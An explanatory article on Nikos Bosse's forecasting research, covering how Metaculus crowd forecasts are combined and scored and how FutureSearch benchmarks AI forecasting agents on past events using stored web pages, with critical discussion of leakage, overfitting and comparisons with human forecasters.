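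Several readers doubted that Bosse had found the best forecasters. Reputation depended on how many Metaculus points a user earned compared with others on the same question, and people who forecast late typically earned fewer points. Bosse agreed that a late forecast would usually lower someone's reputation, even if it was accurate. One reader proposed choosing the Best by their past Brier or log scores, since the test used the Brier score. The same reader pointed to a 2014 paper by Mannes, which covered 90 data sets and found that a select group did slightly better than the whole crowd. That paper judged forecasts by their average distance from the outcome, which is not a proper score. Bosse agreed that another measure of past performance might change his results.

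Another reader thought the recency weighting might explain all of the crowd's advantage. Among 200 people, someone is usually updating, while ten experts may leave their forecasts untouched for months. Bosse guessed that this accounted for "at least a sizable part" of it. Astral Codex Ten reported that in Alexander's 2023 contest, where entrants gave a single set of answers, the average of 56 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) beat the average of all participants. That is only one contest, but it suggests that Bosse's finding applies mainly to forecasts that stay open for a long time. His finding also doesn't show that a paid team working together would lose to a crowd.

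Bosse had earlier studied the effect of crowd size alone in *More Is Probably More*, written under the name nikos (2023). He took questions with at least 150 early forecasters and repeatedly drew smaller random groups of those forecasters. Larger groups were more accurate on average, and each doubling cut the Brier score by a roughly similar percentage, though the gain probably shrank as groups grew. The scores became much steadier up to about 30 forecasters and changed little after that. Small groups were more likely to miss the newest forecasts, so he thought the analysis somewhat overstated the benefit of larger groups.

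### What one forecaster adds

A user who copies the Community Prediction can get an excellent score without telling anyone anything new. In another Metaculus analysis, Bosse therefore measured how much each person changed the combined forecast. He deleted all of a user's forecasts on a question, recalculated the Community Prediction for the whole time the question was open, and compared the Brier scores:

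contribution = Brier score with the user − Brier score without the user

A negative number means the user helped. He left out questions with fewer than five forecasters and those where the average Community Prediction was above 95% or below 5%.

More than 90% of contributions changed the Brier score by less than 2%, but even on questions with over 100 forecasters, one person could improve or worsen it by 5–10%. The average contribution helped, while the average user did slight harm. These averages differ because people who forecast often count more in the first, and among those who had forecast on at least 100 questions, the average user helped.

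People with better scores tended to contribute more to the crowd's forecast, but the two were only loosely related. If the crowd says 90% and someone answers 5%, their score may be poor, yet they may pull the crowd in the right direction. Someone who says 90% when the crowd is at 97% gets a good score if the event happens, but has probably made the crowd's forecast worse. Even repeating the current Community Prediction could change its score by more than 10%. According to Bosse, this is because an extra forecast at the median makes the Community Prediction slower to move when news arrives.

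Forecasts more confident than the crowd's tended to improve the crowd forecast, which is consistent with the way the Metaculus Prediction pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Bosse called the work exploratory and ran no significance tests. The results also depend on the recency-weighted median, which can jump when a single forecast is added, so different people might score well if forecasts were combined another way.

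### Judging a forecaster without a rival

Sometimes there is no second forecaster to compare with. Bosse, again as nikos (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, proposed comparing forecasters with their own expectations. Someone who says *q* and believes it expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). If the true chance is *p*, the actual score will on average be worse than that by

(*q* − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

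If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% expects a score of 0.09 but averages 0.17. A forecaster who says 70% expects 0.21 but also averages 0.17. A score worse than the forecaster expected therefore points to overconfidence, and a better score points to underconfidence.

A forecaster can easily cheat the comparison between expected and actual scores by saying 50% every time. Both scores are then 0.25, so the forecaster seems to judge their own accuracy perfectly. In the simulations for the Metaculus essay, over- and underconfidence mainly changed the expected score, while random errors mainly changed the actual score. When both scores are high, the questions may be hard or the forecaster may be staying close to 50%.

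The method is more useful for checking how easy the questions were. Bosse's fictional oracle of Delphi has a Brier score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster would average that score only on questions with probabilities of around 91% or 9%. Metaculus's score of 0.084 in the comparison with Manifold likewise suggests that the outcomes were fairly predictable much of the time.

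## Testing AI forecasters: the work at FutureSearch

Testing an AI forecaster, like testing a human one, takes hundreds of questions, and someone has to write them and find out the answers. Bosse and his colleagues at FutureSearch have had language models do both. If the events are months away, newer models may have replaced the tested ones before their forecasts can be scored, so the team has also tested AI on events that have already happened.

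### Stored web pages

An agent that forecasts a past event must not be able to look up what happened. Search engines can restrict results by date, but some later information still gets through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues found that Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions, and revealed the answer for 41%. A language model that read the pages with leaked information had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 without the leaked information.

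FutureSearch built RetroSearch, a search tool that shows agents only pages saved in advance. When an agent enters a query, RetroSearch runs it on live Google and discards every result without a saved copy. A small language model writes new snippets from the saved text, and the agent receives a list that looks like ordinary search results.

The first use was Deep Research Bench, a set of 89 research tasks such as finding how many medical device recalls fall into one of the US regulator's categories. The live web changes from week to week, so two models tested a month apart would face different tasks. In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found that agents did about as well with saved pages as with the live web. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.51, and they guessed that a capable person with plenty of time would reach about 0.8. They listed themselves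 alphabetically, so Bosse's first place doesn't indicate his share of the work. By June 2026, the top score was 0.553 on a version with 169 tasks, according to FutureSearch (2026), but the tasks and agents had changed, so this score can't be compared directly with the 2025 one.

In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) used saved web pages to test AI agents on events whose outcomes were already known. The agents could use only material from before the outcome, a method they call pastcasting. Each question came with tens of thousands of pages, and the results were comparable to those of agents that used the live internet to forecast future events. The first edition had 299 questions from 2025, but newer models soon had training data from after the events.

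*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that saved pages limit agents' research to what a benchmark's makers chose to collect. Google's ranking of the results may also subtly leak later information, because it reflects what is relevant on the day of the test. If a strike has since been called off, for example, pages about the negotiations might appear higher up. Bosse and colleagues acknowledged this in the Deep Research Bench paper, but assumed that the effect was minimal and did nothing to prevent it.

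### Writing and resolving 1,499 questions

Pastcasting needs fresh questions each time newer models appear. In their January 2026 paper, Bosse and colleagues automated the writing of these questions. They started with 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts from Stockfisher, one for each company in the S&P 500. An agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Without the search, models tended to write questions about events that had already been postponed. A second agent turned each of the 14,073 rough questions into a full one, with definitions, dates and a source for the answer.

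Other agents then checked every question:

- One judged whether more research and better judgement would improve a forecast, and another whether the wording was clear. A question needed the top grade, "great", from both.
- A third judged whether an agent would be able to find the answer. Only "very certainly yes" was good enough.
- A fourth made a quick forecast, so that the team could drop questions with near-certain answers. There were few of these, and the team kept them.

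After removing duplicates, the team had 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts. They included whether the Haas team would finish the 2025 Formula 1 season with at least 55 points and whether US regulators would approve a certain drug for dry eyes by the end of the year.

In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The system resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, and annulled five. An expert forecaster who resolved 100 of the questions by hand found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

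Based on this sample, the system resolves an estimated 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. These errors can worsen the scores of confident forecasts the most. A forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the answer is no, but 0.90 if the system mistakenly records a yes. By a rough calculation, two wrong answers in 100 would add about 0.01 to a model's Brier score. That has little effect on how the models rank, since they are all scored against the same wrong answers, but it makes their absolute scores look worse.

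The paper also claims that its automated questions are better than those on Metaculus, where about 8% have been annulled. The expert thought three of the 100 checked questions should be annulled, which gives an estimate of 3.9%. The interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. If the true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would still contain three or fewer questions that should be annulled about 4% of the time. The automated questions may well be better, but a sample of 100 is too small to be sure. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for much longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

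Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions less favorably. They rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and 25 (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting. The paper lists 122 (75.2%) as accepted, but this must be a mistake for 112, which matches the percentage and brings the total to 149.

### What the models' scores show

The test had two stages. In October 2025, agents researched each question on the live web. A model then read the research and gave a probability. Separating the stages let the team add Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, by giving it research that GPT-5 had already done.

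| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The last two columns come from splitting the Brier score into parts. The authors sorted each model's *N* forecasts into ten bins by probability. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ forecasts that average *f*ₖ, a share *o*ₖ of its questions resolved yes, and the share for all questions is *ō*, then

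Brier = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first term is the calibration error, for which lower is better. The second is refinement, which measures how well the model separates events that happen from events that don't. Higher is better, because the formula subtracts it. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the calculation is

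0.013 − 0.085 + 0.207 ≈ 0.134

(The rounded parts add up to 0.135.) A forecaster who gave every question a 29% chance of resolving yes, the share that did, would have scored 0.207. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from refinement.

The models' ranking was stable. When the authors redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. It used the same research as GPT-5, so its lead over GPT-5 reflects better judgement of that evidence. All five models have since been superseded, and the more lasting result is that the questions could be used to distinguish between models of different forecasting ability.

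Every model overestimated how likely events were, on average. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. When one of the questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no.

They then put more effort into forecasting 500 of the questions. An agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, GPT-5 researched and forecast those, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before giving its final answer. This improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The authors call the gain significant, but the subquestion method scored better in only 94.4% of the random redraws, and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level would require 97.5%. GPT-5 also researched the subquestions two days later, so its research could include slightly newer information.

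The gain came entirely from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions seem to have made the probabilities more realistic without helping the model tell which events would happen. If so, correcting its forecasts afterwards for past over- or underconfidence might have achieved much the same at a lower cost.

### Where good agents go wrong

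In April 2026, the same questions became the second edition of Bench to the Future, BTF-2. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes this edition and lists Bosse as the last of five authors. The team removed 82 questions that were ambiguous, at risk of being resolved wrongly, or answerable before they were asked. They kept 1,417 and saved about 10,100 web pages for each. The removed questions were probably easy, because Gemini 3 Pro's original forecasts score 0.138 on the smaller set.

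This time, the agents did their own research on the saved pages. On the 1,367 questions with complete results, the agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.130, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.141 and GPT-5.4 0.152. FutureSearch's own agent scored 0.119. It averages several runs, looks at forecasts for related questions and corrects for past errors in calibration, among other things. A simple average of four single agents scored 0.125, so averaging alone could account for almost half of the FutureSearch agent's lead over Opus.

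Opus outperformed the other single agents because of its research. When the team gave all the models the same research summaries and no search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.141 and Opus scored 0.153. The agent running Grok 4.20 performed worst of the single agents but had the smallest calibration error. Its probabilities were realistic on average but did little to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

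To find out what kind of mistakes a good agent makes, expert forecasters examined 130 questions on which Opus had done especially badly, either overall or compared with FutureSearch's agent. They judged most of the forecasts to be high quality but found serious reasoning errors in 24. Opus sometimes relied on base rates after the process behind them had changed. It also sometimes argued that an extreme outcome was unlikely, then gave too low a probability to a milder one that would also have counted. In other cases, it misjudged what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they said.

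One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would start a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president had said at a press conference that the next phase would be "total". He had also said that the union would meet again before deciding. Opus read this but left it out of its final reasoning, and gave a probability of 72%. FutureSearch's agent gave 30%, citing progress in the talks and the approaching Christmas break. The union signed an agreement with the government in December, and no such strike took place.

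Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and reuse bill. Opus gave it a 30% chance, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes without holding them. None of its 17 searches mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. FutureSearch's agent treated the summit as a strong reason for the house to act and gave the bill a 70% chance. The house passed it 12 days before the summit opened.

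These cases are persuasive because the overlooked evidence was available at the time. The authors say that comparing Opus with a better forecaster guards against hindsight, but it does so only partly, because they picked questions where FutureSearch's agent ended up much closer to the outcome, and these will include some where it was lucky. A better check would be to have the experts judge both forecasts without knowing what happened.

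### An agent and its own benchmark

FutureSearch's agent is hard to judge fairly on a benchmark that the company used to develop it. If a team tries many changes and keeps those that improve the score, some will have helped only by chance. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's better accuracy and calibration may partly reflect such overfitting. They declare no competing interests, but all five work at FutureSearch, which says in its announcement of the BTF-2 dataset (2026) that it offers the same agent to customers. The dataset includes the agent's forecasts and the outcomes, so outsiders can at least check the score.

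The same concern applies to BTF-3, FutureSearch's current edition. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how FutureSearch tests changes to its agent on the full set of questions, which costs about $2,000 a time and gives results within hours. The set had 1,907 questions then and has 2,386 now, some with numerical answers. On a combined score where lower is better, FutureSearch's agent scores 0.116, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.120 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.132. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.135, but FutureSearch ran it at low reasoning effort and the Claude models at extra-high effort, so this isn't an equal comparison.

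The comparison also depends on the software around each model. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 when FutureSearch switched from its own agent software to OpenAI's, more than the gap between FutureSearch's agent and Opus 5. The same switch made no significant difference to Opus 4.8 at high effort. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the BTF-3 results, leaves out FutureSearch's agent because that agent combines several runs.

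A further risk is that a model already knows the answers. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to draw on later knowledge in BTF-2. The BTF-3 questions date from late April and May 2026, and Opus 5's training data runs to May. FutureSearch therefore quizzed Opus 5 on five events from that May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. This was a small test, but Opus 5's advantage was also no greater on questions that resolved close to the end of its training data, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models. FutureSearch concluded that no outcomes had leaked, but it could not rule out that knowing more about that spring's news helped Opus 5 to search. FutureSearch's own agent also uses Opus 5.

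Live tournaments avoid both problems, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made and someone else scores them. FutureSearch treats them as the real test. By mid-November 2026, its agent had come second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament for bots, with 5,784 points to the winner's 5,803. It had also won three of the 11 two-week contests scored since June and finished in the top ten in all but one. On ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, FutureSearch's best entry was 19th of 506, with 67.6 points to the leader's 69.5. These results put the agent among the best AI forecasters, but not clearly ahead of the others.

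How the agent compares with people is less certain. That summer, it scored above the third-placed human in one Metaculus contest and the second-placed human in another. Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten every bot in earlier seasons, including FutureSearch's. FutureSearch also says its agent is ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the superforecasters made those predictions two years ago, on entirely different questions. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty, but that is a weaker comparison than having both answer the same questions. Hatch has a stake too, since he writes for Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters. He has invited AI companies to a direct contest and says none has accepted.

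### Forecasting as a measure of intelligence

In their January 2026 paper, Bosse and four co-authors call forecasting "a robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". They see progress in forecasting as a sign of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and think it should inform estimates of when AGI will arrive. They do not say how much a given improvement in Brier score should change such an estimate.

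Forecasting draws on many abilities, including research, weighing evidence and understanding what people want. Calling a test on past events "ungameable" goes too far, because leaks and overfitting can both raise a score. The claim is easier to defend for live questions, but even there, averaging several runs or correcting calibration can improve a score without making the underlying model more intelligent.

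Bosse does not appear to have published views of his own on the risks of AI.
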